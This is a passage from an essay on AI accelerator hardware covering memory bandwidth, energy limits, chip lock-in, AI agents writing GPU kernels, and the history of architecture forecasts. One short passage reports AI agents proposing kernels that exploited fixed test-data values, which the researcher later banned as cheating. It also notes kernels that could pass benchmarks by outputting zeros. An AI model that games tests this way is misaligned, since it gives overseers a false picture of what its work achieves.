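These rates are for Nvidia's B200 accelerator. Nvidia's specifications list 64 terabytes per second for a server with eight B200s, or 8 per chip. They also list 72 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for the server, but only if the chips can skip certain zeros among the weights. Otherwise the rate is half as high, or 4.5 quadrillion per chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives the same two numbers.

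Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, now in full production, does 17.5 quadrillion such operations per second. Nvidia lists its bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second on one page and 19.2 on another. At those rates, the transfer would take 3.2 to 3.6 milliseconds and the arithmetic 0.008 milliseconds. A B200 needs about 560 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, and a Rubin needs 800 to 900, so the newer chip is faster but has less bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed has long grown faster than bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold.

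### Serving many users at once

A chip that serves many users can use batching, which means fetching each weight once and using it for everyone's next token. The transfer still takes 8.75 milliseconds, while each user adds 0.03 milliseconds of arithmetic. At about 280 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the transfer, and the B200 would generate about 32,000 tokens a second.

One chip can't reach that number with this model, because each conversation also takes up memory. The model keeps a record of the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, and rereads it for every new token. For a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. A B200 has 180 GB of memory, so once the weights are loaded it has room for about 80 of the shorter conversations or only two of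 the longer ones. To generate one more token for each of the 80, the chip reads nearly the whole memory, which takes about 22 milliseconds, while the arithmetic on the weights takes 2.5 milliseconds. It now generates about 3,600 tokens a second, roughly 32 times as many as for one user, but reading memory still limits its speed.

Batching changes the energy balance even more. At 3.44 pJ per bit moved and 0.52 pJ per operation, generating a token for a single user takes about 1.9 joules for memory traffic and 0.07 joules for arithmetic. With 80 users sharing the weights, memory traffic falls to about 0.06 joules per token, slightly less than arithmetic. People who disagree about whether moving data accounts for most of AI's energy use may be assuming different numbers of users.

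Training and the first reading of a user's prompt both process many tokens at once. Ma and Patterson describe this work as often limited by arithmetic. A machine with no von Neumann bottleneck would therefore help much more with generating text than with training.

Software has also removed much of the traffic. GPT-3 (2020) would need a 19.3 GB cache for 4,000 tokens, about 15 times as much as the Llama model. Llama needs less mainly because each group of its attention heads, the parts that use information from earlier tokens, shares one set of cached data. Engineers can also compress weights to three or four bits each with little loss of accuracy, which at least halves the traffic in the example above.

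Another remedy is to split the model among many chips, each with its own path to memory. But the chips then have to exchange results and wait for each other. *LIMINAL* (2025), a mathematical model of these limits, finds that systems with HBM3e level off at about 750 tokens per second for each user of a 405-billion-weight model.

### Why large machines need local memory

Waiting for data would be a problem even with perfect components. In *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, Bilardi and Preparata (1993) asked what parallel computers would look like once engineers reached the physical limits on signal speed (the speed of light) and device size.

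Every memory cell takes up some area, so a flat memory with four times as many cells is twice as wide, and a signal takes twice as long to cross it. Access time therefore grows at least as fast as the square root of the memory's size, or the cube root if engineers can build the memory as a solid block. Signals on real chips travel much slower than light. By Dally's figures, a signal takes 16 nanoseconds to travel 40 millimetres across a chip, while light would take 0.13 nanoseconds. A processor running at 3 billion cycles a second goes through 48 cycles in those 16 nanoseconds.

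Bilardi and Preparata conclude that a machine can keep growing efficiently only if it consists of modules of limited size, each connected to its neighbours, as in a square grid. They also find that the speedup from adding processors can exceed the number of processors. If 16 processors each hold a sixteenth of the memory, each part is a quarter as wide as the whole, so access takes a quarter of the time. On a task that divides perfectly and spends nearly all its time on memory access, the machine could be up to 64 times as fast as one with a single processor.

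Processors usually cope with slow memory by doing other work while they wait, as GPUs do by switching between thousands of threads. Bilardi and Preparata argue that this ultimately fails. One difficulty is that the waiting threads need storage near the processor, and that storage takes up space too. Machines with one processor can partly avoid the problem. In a University of Padua thesis, Milani agrees that no physical memory can keep its access time constant as it grows, but describes a memory that can work on many requests at once, and sequential machines that run certain programs in the best possible time.

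This is a strong argument against very large von Neumann machines in the strict sense, but not against stored-program machines, because every module in the grid could be an ordinary processor with its own memory, like the cores of a wafer-scale chip. Bilardi and Preparata did not say when the limits would matter. They expected machines to approach the limits very gradually, and they studied the end point.

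Communication can also use more energy than computation even when memory is local. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the brain's grey matter uses about 1.67 watts for communication and 0.05 watts for computation, although the brain stores what it learns in the connections between its neurons.

### Whether programmers should count distance

Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by counting steps on an idealised machine. In the random access machine (RAM), an addition and a memory access each count as one step, wherever the data is. The parallel version, the PRAM, lets any number of processors take such steps at the same time. Dally calls for replacing these models with one in which arithmetic still counts as one unit, but a memory access counts as more the further the data has to travel.

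Dally's main example is adding up a large table spread over 16 chips with 256 cores each. If every core first sums the numbers in its own memory and the cores then combine their totals, most data travels about a millimetre. If the numbers and the work are scattered at random, most accesses go to another chip. The two programs are equal in the PRAM model, but the second uses about 350 times as much energy by Dally's calculation (a later passage gives 230).

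In the other example, the model that counts steps ranks the wrong program first. During training, a computer needs each layer's intermediate results again. Writing one result to outside memory and reading it back takes 640 pJ. Recalculating it takes n multiply-and-add steps at 0.16 pJ each, where n is the width of the layer. Recalculation involves many more steps, but it uses less energy for any layer narrower than 4,000, and about one-sixteenth as much at a width of 256.

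Uzi Vishkin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, replied in Communications of the ACM that people who can program parallel machines are the scarce resource. Software for ordinary processors flourished because programmers could write code once and it would run faster on each new generation. He argued that making programmers track distances would drive more of them away. Vishkin wants them to express all the parallelism they can see and leave the placement of data to compilers and hardware. His group built a prototype that worked this way, and nearly a thousand students at one high school in Virginia programmed it over 12 years.

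Dally and Vishkin are closer on AI than their articles suggest. Vishkin accepts Dally's model for accelerators and for specialised routines that run often enough to justify the effort. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in neural networks, is one such routine. Its memory accesses follow a fixed pattern, so a few experts can arrange the data well and everyone else can use their code. Vishkin's objection is much stronger for less regular programs, because neither the programmer nor the compiler can know in advance where the next piece of data will be.

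Dally also explains why this gap has become more visible. On a general-purpose processor, fetching and managing the instruction raises the energy of a 0.02 pJ addition to 80 pJ, so a memory access uses only about 15 times as much energy as an add instruction. An accelerator removes most of that overhead, and most of the remaining energy is spent moving data across distance.

### The lowest possible energy

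The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 16-bit operation at 0.52 pJ uses roughly 180 million times as much energy. The gap narrows when we account for the many bits an operation erases, but it is still very large.

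Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits, and moving a bit erases nothing. Moving data takes a lot of energy because of the way chips charge their wires, and no known law requires it to take as much as it does now. In Muehlhauser's interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, put the energy of one logic gate and its wires at about 50,000 kT. The wires accounted for 75 to 90% of energy use.

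How close can ordinary chips get? Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, made an estimate for the research group Epoch AI. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. Their model adds up two costs for a 4-bit operation:

- **Switching transistors:** 30 to 3,000 switches, at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules each.
- **Charging wires:** 30 to 3,000 wires, with an average length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres and a supply voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The energy is proportional to the length and to the square of the voltage.

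The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the transistors and about the same for the wires. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a typical ceiling of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. They then assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit operations. That is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists a later chip at 2.25 × 10¹² operations per joule, and the ceiling is about 130 times that.

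Katti and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They put the minimum energy for CMOS at around 0.1 pJ per operation, which would allow only about a fourfold improvement on that chip, and they conclude that further progress needs new devices and materials. But one of the sources they cite for this minimum is Ho and colleagues' paper, whose 16-bit estimate works out at about 0.003 pJ. Katti and colleagues' chip comparison also includes Loihi 2, a digital CMOS chip, at 15 trillion operations per joule, or 0.07 pJ each. Its operations are simpler than 16-bit arithmetic, but 0.1 pJ can't be the minimum for every kind of operation. Ho and colleagues' wide range seems safer to rely on.

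Their ceiling assumes wires that average at most 190 nanometres, so it covers arithmetic but not moving data to a memory chip, a distance many thousands of times longer. In the single-user example, arithmetic takes only about 4% of the energy, so reaching the ceiling would save almost nothing unless memory also improved.

### Reversible computing

A machine could in principle go below Landauer's limit by never erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one. If the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, and the information about which one did is lost. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and returns three. It flips the third bit if the first two are both 1 and otherwise changes nothing, so applying it twice restores the original bits. A reversible computer would calculate an answer, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards to return its memory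 to its starting state without erasing anything.

Reversible circuits would charge their wires gradually and recover most of the energy instead of turning it into heat. The slower they charge, the less energy they waste, so a reversible machine would need more hardware to do the same work in the same time.

DeBenedictis said that many respected scientists considered reversible computing feasible but challenging, and that if they were right, there would be no general lower limit on the energy of a computation. In 2014, he knew of no one with funding to work on it. He expected a demonstration within a few years but not wide use by 2030, except perhaps where power is very expensive, as in spacecraft or medical implants. The theory is sound, but at 50,000 kT per gate, computers are still far from the limit it would overcome, and engineers can save a great deal of energy before they need to stop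 erasing bits. Ho and colleagues think AI training would require such radical changes only beyond about 10³⁵ operations, some ten billion times the computation used for GPT-4.

### How much the physics settles

Moving data a shorter distance takes less energy, but the design with the shortest distance isn't always the best. Ma and Patterson compare two ways of bringing arithmetic closer to memory. Small processors on the memory chip itself could provide 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, and processors on a separate chip right next to the memory could provide 2 to 5 times. They still prefer the separate chip for data centres, because putting processors on the memory chip would force programmers to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need each other's data, and because logic built in a memory factory is slower and uses more power. They find the choice less clear for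 phones, which run smaller models for one user.

*RPU* proposes a smaller HBM stack with shorter internal paths. The stack would use 1.45 pJ per bit, less than half as much as HBM3e, but would cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte. Systolic arrays, larger batches and weights with fewer bits also cut energy, and all of them can be used in machines with a separate memory.

If energy is a small part of the cost of AI, the price of AI will fall by less than its energy use. Ho and colleagues said in 2023 that energy was a small part, but DeBenedictis said in 2014 that powering a computer over its lifetime cost about as much as buying it. Ma and Patterson note that even where electricity is cheap, the supply of power often limits how much computing a data centre can hold.

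DeBenedictis listed ten ways to get more computation per dollar after 2020, including better von Neumann machines, new accelerators, 3D chips, optical connections, analogue devices and neuromorphic designs. He guessed that each could bring a 10- to 100-fold gain in efficiency, and that together they could exceed everything Moore's law had delivered. Multiplying the gains overstates the total because some of them overlap. New accelerators, for example, get much of their advantage from parallelism, which is another item on the list. But he was right that progress could continue if a few of the ten failed. In 2014, someone could have predicted from Horowitz's figures that designers would try to shorten the path to memory, but not that they would do it mainly by stacking ordinary memory beside digital processors.

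## Why the winning design is hard to foresee

Moving data takes time and energy, so designers have a reason to put memory close to the circuits that do arithmetic. But many kinds of machine do that, and buyers don't always end up with the best one. Which design wins also depends on which machine people buy first, which algorithms researchers are using, how quickly existing chips improve, and how long a new chip takes to design.

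### How early purchases can decide the winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of lock-in, which occurs when a technology persists because software, skills and investment have gathered around it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. This is often true of computers, because every buyer adds to the demand for software and gives the manufacturer more experience.

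Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half are of type R, who start out preferring A, and half are of type S, who start out preferring B. These invented values illustrate the model:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | 110, plus 3 for each earlier sale of A | 100, plus 3 for each earlier sale of B |
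| S buyer | 100, plus 3 for each earlier sale of A | 105, plus 3 for each earlier sale of B |

A is the better technology here. With equal sales, it is worth 2.5 more than B to the average buyer.

Suppose the first two buyers are R. They choose A, which is now worth 106 to an S buyer, while B is worth 105. From then on both types choose A, and its lead grows. If the buyers instead arrive in the order S, S, R, S, S, S, B has five sales and A has one, so the next R buyer would get 113 from A and 115 from B. R buyers then choose B, as S buyers already do, and B takes the rest of the market.

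Because the next buyer is equally likely to be R or S, A's lead goes up or down by one at random until one type switches. A wins if it gets two sales ahead before B gets four ahead. In a random walk, the chance of that is 4/(2 + 4), or two-thirds, and the contest lasts eight purchases on average. The worse technology therefore wins a third of the time. Someone who knew every number in the table could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. Reversing the result soon becomes expensive. If B wins as above and then sells another 100 units, an R buyer would need a subsidy of more than 300 to choose A.

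Performance is much easier to predict than the winning design in this example. Whichever technology wins, it is worth between 400 and 410 to the next buyer once it has sold 100 units. This supports forecasting performance without predicting design, but it depends on A and B improving at the same rate. If each sale of B added only 2 to its value, B would be worth about 300 after 100 sales.

Arthur had worked through the model in more detail in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), including cases without lock-in. If the gains from adoption level off, both technologies can survive. If adoption makes a technology worse, as when the good dam sites for hydroelectric power run out, the two settle into stable market shares. In the model, nobody owns A or B or sets its price, whereas chip companies own their designs, and one that falls behind can sell at a loss to catch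 up.

### How hardware and algorithms select each other

Unlike the buyers in Arthur's model, whose needs are fixed, AI researchers can change what they need, and they tend to keep the algorithms that run well on the machines they have. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

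Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods, including backpropagation, by the end of the 1980s. But neural networks need a lot of matrix multiplication, which CPUs did badly because of the von Neumann bottleneck. Several groups built special machines, but many of these suited the logic programs that dominated AI at the time, and the ones for neural networks never had enough customers to pay for new versions. In the 2000s, researchers found that they could train neural networks on GPUs, whose development video game sales had already funded. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

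This history supports much of Hooker's argument, since the methods existed for decades and succeeded soon after suitable hardware became available. But Google's result shows that CPUs could train the networks at a higher price, and researchers had also gained much larger collections of labelled images. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. We can most safely conclude that hardware affected when neural networks succeeded and how much they cost to train.

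Researchers were already arguing correctly in the early 1980s that neural networks needed massive parallelism, but they could hardly have predicted that it would come from graphics chips designed for video games.

Today's best models may look best partly because they suit today's chips. Hooker describes a 2019 paper on the difficulty of training capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. The networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs, which designers had optimised for matrix multiplication. Few researchers will spend years on an idea that runs slowly, so nobody finds out how good it could become. Chip designers then optimise further for matrix multiplication because the popular models rely on it.

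If so, testing a neuromorphic chip on a transformer, the design behind most current language models, gives the GPU an advantage. The best algorithm for the neuromorphic chip may not have been invented yet. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and good examples are hard to find. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that transformer hardware could hold back text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and revises it repeatedly. This example is doubtful because revising many words at once takes more arithmetic for each weight fetched, which GPUs do well.

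Hardware adapts to algorithms that have already proved useful. Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to support compressed networks better, and Nvidia's B200 can use weights with very few bits and skip some of the weights that are zero. But a new idea usually has to succeed on existing chips before anyone builds a chip for it.

### How far the incumbent moves

A new chip competes with whatever is on sale when it arrives, which will be better than the chips its designers started from. Suppose it is designed to be G times as good as today's incumbent and takes t years to arrive, while the incumbent improves by a fraction g each year. Then:

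lead on arrival = G / (1 + g)ᵗ

If a challenger is designed to be 10 times better than the current incumbent but takes four years to build, and the incumbent improves by 40% a year, the incumbent will be 3.8 times better by the time the challenger is ready. The challenger will then be only 2.6 times better than the incumbent, and unless it also improves, it will lose that lead in less than three more years.

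The result depends heavily on the incumbent's rate of improvement. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* takes two CPU rates from a 2018 lecture by John Hennessy and David Patterson. The GPU rates below follow from Ma and Patterson's figures for 2012 to 2022.

| Incumbent | Gain per year | What remains of a tenfold lead after four years |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, one thread, by 2018 | 3% | 8.9 |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 33% | 3.2 |
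| Example above | 40% | 2.6 |
| CPU, one thread, 1980s | 52% | 1.9 |
| GPU 64-bit arithmetic | 55% | 1.7 |

Speed of development therefore matters a lot. Google wanted its first TPU to have 10 times the cost-performance of GPUs, and Jouppi and colleagues say the chip went from design to deployment in 15 months. If the incumbent improved by 40% a year, a 15-month delay would reduce a tenfold lead to 6.6-fold.

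The buyer also has to move its software. A 2.6-fold lead in price-performance cuts a $10 million chip bill to about $3.8 million. If rewriting and testing the software costs more than the $6.2 million saved, the buyer should stay with the incumbent.

### Designing for future workloads

Designers also have to guess what the chip will be used for. Google's Jeff Dean explains in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) that a chip often takes 18 to 24 months to design and get working in a data centre, and must then stay useful for at least three years to pay for itself, so its designers need to predict what machine learning will look like two to five years ahead.

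*Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that neural networks grew by a factor of 1.5 each year. At that rate, a chip that takes two years to deploy and is used for three would run networks 2.3 times as large as those its designers knew when it is first deployed, and 7.6 times as large by the end. The kinds of network also changed, and some turned out to need floating-point arithmetic even for inference. Designers who want to deploy a chip sooner may have to omit features. For example, the first TPU had no special support for networks with many zero weights because adding it would have delayed deployment.

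Sceptics thought that changes in neural networks would quickly make specialised AI chips obsolete. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reviews five generations of TPUs and finds that the principles behind the second TPU lasted, while its parts became larger and faster. The networks changed a great deal but kept relying on matrix multiplication. This is good evidence that a specialised design can last, though this one may have lasted partly because Google's researchers had TPUs and therefore a reason to invent networks that ran well on them.

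### What has weakened lock-in

The end of Dennard scaling made specialised chips much more attractive. When CPU performance grew 52% a year, a specialised chip's tenfold advantage shrank to less than twofold in four years, so waiting for the next CPU was often sensible. Once growth slowed to 3% a year, most of that advantage remained after four years. But the main incumbent in AI is now the GPU, which has improved much faster than 3% a year, so the CPU slowdown helps the next challenger less than it helped the TPU.

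AI companies also buy enough chips to pay for custom designs. Hooker estimated that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million to develop. Peake reports that Anthropic plans to use up to a million TPUs. Spread over a million chips, $80 million adds $80 to the cost of each, and even a design that cost 10 times as much would add only $800.

A challenger can also concentrate on a few operations. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that GPUs running a language model with 70 billion weights spent about 86% of their time on matrix multiplication and attention routines that Nvidia and others had already optimised. A chip that ran those routines 10 times as fast and everything else at the same speed would run the whole model about 4.4 times as fast. Its designers could get most of the benefit by writing a few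 routines very well.

They would still need to write the rest. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, reports that a single missing operation can stop the company from running a model entirely on a new chip, even if that operation takes little time. Part of the model may then have to run on separate CPU servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay in a system that must answer within 100. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations just to prepare data. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and optimise one operation for one kind of chip, so 160 operations would take one person between 6 and 25 years.

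### AI agents that port code

AI agents are making code porting much cheaper. In an example from ordinary software, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and supervised up to 64 copies of its Claude model at once. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, and writes that until very recently a project like Bun could not realistically change its language. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

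Bun ran on the same processors before and after, so its port is weak evidence about performance on an unfamiliar chip. Bun also had a test suite that made over a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Chip software is harder to check. Its basic unit is the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. Testers usually accept a kernel's answers if they are close to a reference. Agarwal and colleagues found that on 4 of 60 problems in a popular benchmark, a kernel could pass by returning only zeros. One kernel appeared 283 times faster than the standard version because it filled in only 0.3% of its output.

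Models are also much worse at writing code for new chips. In *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write a set of simple operations. It got 92% right in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, but only 14% in Ascend C, a language for a different family of AI chips with little public code. They then gave it up to 30 attempts at each operation and a memory of what had worked. On a mixture of simple and harder operations in Ascend C, it now got 83% right, compared with 11% from repeated attempts alone.

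Newer models can learn to program a chip from very little information. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, Chun (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to program a FuriosaAI accelerator, whose programming language was recent and poorly documented. The agents summarised the manual, measured the chip with small test programs and collected 141 rules about what its compiler would accept. In 12 days they made three kernels an average of 9.3 times as fast as the official versions. The official versions were slow, so a better comparison is with the estimated minimum time for moving each kernel's weights. The final kernels took only 11 to 25% longer than that. The agents also proposed kernels that exploited fixed values in the test data. Chun accepted these at first, but later banned them as cheating and left them out of the results.

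Three kernels are far fewer than a company needs, but larger projects have had similar results. Meta's system produced correct versions of 160 operations on each of three platforms, including Meta's own chip, and cut development from weeks to hours. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports correct TPU kernels for all 50 benchmark tasks, although it allowed larger numerical errors on some. On eight tasks that also had human-written kernels, the agents' kernels ran 2.32 times as fast as the reference code, while the human-written ones ran 2.02 times as fast.

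Agents help much less on Nvidia's chips, where experts have already spent years on the important routines. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested seven models on an Nvidia GPU with stricter checks, and none beat the standard software on average. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that AI-written kernels would speed up the transformers they studied by only 1 to 3%. AI coding therefore helps Nvidia's challengers more than Nvidia, by supplying software that Nvidia already has.

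This applies best to programmable digital chips, whose results an agent can compare with a reference. An analogue in-memory chip gives slightly different answers on each device, so an agent would have more trouble telling a programming mistake from noise. Agents that port code also can't shorten the time it takes a factory to make a chip.

In Arthur's model, cheaper porting makes each earlier sale matter less to the next buyer, because the buyer depends less on software written for other customers. If each sale adds 0.3 instead of the 3 in the earlier example, A has to get 17 sales ahead to win and B has to get 34 ahead. The contest then lasts 578 purchases on average instead of eight, but A's chance of winning is still two-thirds. Cheaper porting would let competing designs coexist for much longer without making the winner easier to predict.

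## Past forecasts of computer architecture and their outcomes

Engineers have been predicting the end of the conventional computer for about 60 years. In 1972, the designers of the Illiac IV, an early parallel supercomputer, wrote that the turn away from conventional computers had begun in the mid-1960s, when faster circuits started to bring diminishing returns. *Historical Perspectives and References*, the history appendix to Hennessy and Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, quotes them, along with two writers who argued in 1989 that sequential machines were nearing a limit set by the speed of light. One expected at best "a few million instructions per second". By the end of 2004, Intel was selling a processor that ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second.

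The Illiac IV cost more and ran slower than forecast. One control unit sent the same instruction to many arithmetic units, each with its own data, an arrangement known as SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). The 1966 cost estimate was $8 million, and early predictions put the full machine at a billion operations a second. By 1972 the project had spent $31 million on a quarter of the machine, which never did more than 15 million operations a second. A quarter of the predicted speed would have been 250 million, about 17 times as fast. David Kuck, who designed software for the machine, later said it was very difficult to program and a poor match for its applications. Modern GPUs nevertheless use a close relative of SIMD.

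### Dataflow machines and the Fifth Generation

In 1977 Backus called for non-von Neumann machines but gave no date for them. The dataflow projects he pointed to produced working machines. A group at the University of Manchester had one running in 1981, and Arvind's group at MIT built another with Motorola around 1990. None led to a successful general-purpose product. A dataflow machine has to hold each operand that arrives early and match it with the other one, which adds work to almost every operation. Meanwhile, ordinary microprocessors were doubling in speed every 18 months.

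The dataflow principle survived inside those microprocessors. An "out-of-order" processor takes a window of upcoming instructions, starts each one as soon as its inputs are ready, and then records the results in the program's original order, so programmers don't need to know about the reordering. In 1967, before the dataflow projects began, Robert Tomasulo of IBM published a method for starting instructions out of order. In the 1980s researchers worked out how to record the results in program order, and the combination became standard in fast processors in the 1990s. These processors used dataflow within a window of a few dozen instructions, but still looked like conventional machines to programmers.

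Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build, within ten years, a parallel computer for logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer states facts and rules, and the machine searches for conclusions that follow from them. The project aimed for 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, at least a thousand times the rate of typical machines at the time, and it cost more than 50 billion yen.

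By 1992 its largest prototypes had hundreds of processors and had roughly reached the bottom of the target speed range. Almost nobody wanted them, because ordinary workstations had become much faster at running logic programs and AI research was moving towards methods that learn from data. The design forecast failed. The speed forecast came close, but it used a unit that would matter only if logic programming became the dominant approach.

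### The Connection Machine and the Bell–Hillis bet

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine as a graduate student at MIT's AI laboratory. According to *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995), he reasoned that a puppy recognises faces easily, and a sequential computer doesn't, because a brain handles millions of pieces of information at once. The machine had 65,536 simple processors, each working on one bit at a time. In 1983 Hillis co-founded Thinking Machines to sell it. In *What Is Massively Parallel Computing, and Why Is It Important?* (1992), he described massive parallelism as a transition that was already under way and likely to change people's lives.

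Many experts doubted that so many processors could be useful, because of a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl had set out in 1967. If a fraction s of a program must run sequentially, then N processors speed it up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If s is 5%, the speedup cannot exceed 20, however many processors there are. In the mid-1980s Alan Karp offered $100 for evidence of larger speedups on general-purpose applications. According to The Next Platform (2017), Gordon Bell, a former head of engineering at the computer maker DEC, responded by offering $1,000 a year for the best result. A team at Sandia National Laboratories won in 1987 with a speedup of about 600 on 1,024 processors, which implies that less than 0.1% of the work was sequential. The team calculated that larger problems would bring the speedup to about 1,000, because the parallel part of the work grows faster than the sequential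 part.

Bell still thought that massive parallelism would take longer than Hillis did. In 1989 they made a bet with unusually exact terms, which *Historical Perspectives and References* records:

- **Machines:** supercomputers for scientific work that cost more than $1 million.
- **Date:** the last quarter of 1995.
- **Measure:** the total floating-point work per month that the machines shipped in that quarter could sustain.
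- **Bell's side:** machines with 100 data streams or fewer would supply more of it than machines with 1,000 or more.

Bell won easily. A 1995 survey found only six machines in the world with more than 1,000 data streams. Thinking Machines had filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

Hillis's side lost for two main reasons. Many problems didn't suit a machine in which every processor follows the same instruction, and companies that designed their own simple processors couldn't benefit from the rapid improvement of mass-produced ones. Thinking Machines recognised the second problem and used standard microprocessors in its next model, announced in 1991. Users also had to rewrite their programs. In his August 1992 article *Ultracomputers*, Bell argued that most organisations could not afford to, and that the US government would be foolish to buy the largest machines when much cheaper ones were three years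 away.

Within a decade of the bet's deadline, supercomputers looked much more like what Hillis had expected. In 2005 the 25 fastest were all clusters or similar machines with distributed memory. The fastest, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had 65,536 nodes, as many as the Connection Machine had processors. If the bet had specified 2005, Hillis would probably have won. By 2018 some supercomputers had 10 million cores. Bell had also expected this change, writing in *The Outlook for Scalable Parallel Processing* (1994) that massively parallel machines promised to become the most cost-effective approach within ten years. In a later talk, Bell (2017) dated the era of supercomputers with a single memory from 1965 to 1995, the year he won the bet.

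Whether Hillis was eventually right depends on how much detail we include in his forecast. His prediction that computers would have many thousands of processors came true. Blue Gene's processors, however, were complete computers that could follow separate instructions, unlike those of the first Connection Machine. GPUs are closer to his design, and they now do the pattern recognition that Hillis wanted his machine to do.

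Bell's other forecasts had mixed results. In 1989 he predicted that a computer would sustain a trillion operations a second by 1995, using either 4,000 to 32,000 connected computers or a Connection Machine with several million processing elements. The first winner of his prize to reach that speed did so in 1999, on an IBM system with 5,832 processors, so he was four years too early about the speed but right about one of the two designs. In 1992 he changed his mind about the design. *Ultracomputers* calls a new machine from Kendall Square Research "most likely the blueprint" for future massively parallel computers. Each processor's main memory in that machine worked like a cache, and the hardware copied data into it as the processor needed it. No other company ever sold a computer that worked this way.

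### Clock speeds and the end of Dennard scaling

The semiconductor industry used to publish a joint plan of what its suppliers would have to achieve over the next 15 years. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, had more than 800 contributors and included a year-by-year forecast of processor clock speeds. The table compares that forecast with the much lower one in the 2007 edition, which started at 4.7 GHz and assumed growth of about 8% a year, and with the approximate speed of Intel's fast desktop chips.

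| Year | 2001 forecast | Path from the 2007 edition | Fast Intel desktop chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz | 3 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz | 3.3 GHz |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 7.5 GHz | 3.5 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.4 GHz | 4 GHz |

By 2016 the original forecast was about seven times too high, and even the revised path was more than twice too high.

The cause was the end of Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. Under Dennard scaling, each new generation of chips typically had features 0.7 times as wide as the last. Capacitance and voltage also fell to 0.7 times their previous values, while the clock ran 1.4 times as fast, so each transistor used 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half as much power. It also took up half the area, so the chip gave off no more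 heat per square millimetre than before.

This worked only as long as the voltage kept falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. Lowering the supply voltage slows the transistor unless designers also lower the threshold voltage at which it turns on, and every 0.1-volt cut in the threshold raises the leakage roughly tenfold. By the mid-2000s leakage used so much power that voltages nearly stopped falling. With a constant voltage, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, so each transistor uses about as much power as before in half the area, and each generation would have doubled the heat per square millimetre. Chips were already near the 120 watts or so that manufacturers could cool affordably, so designers kept clock speeds down.

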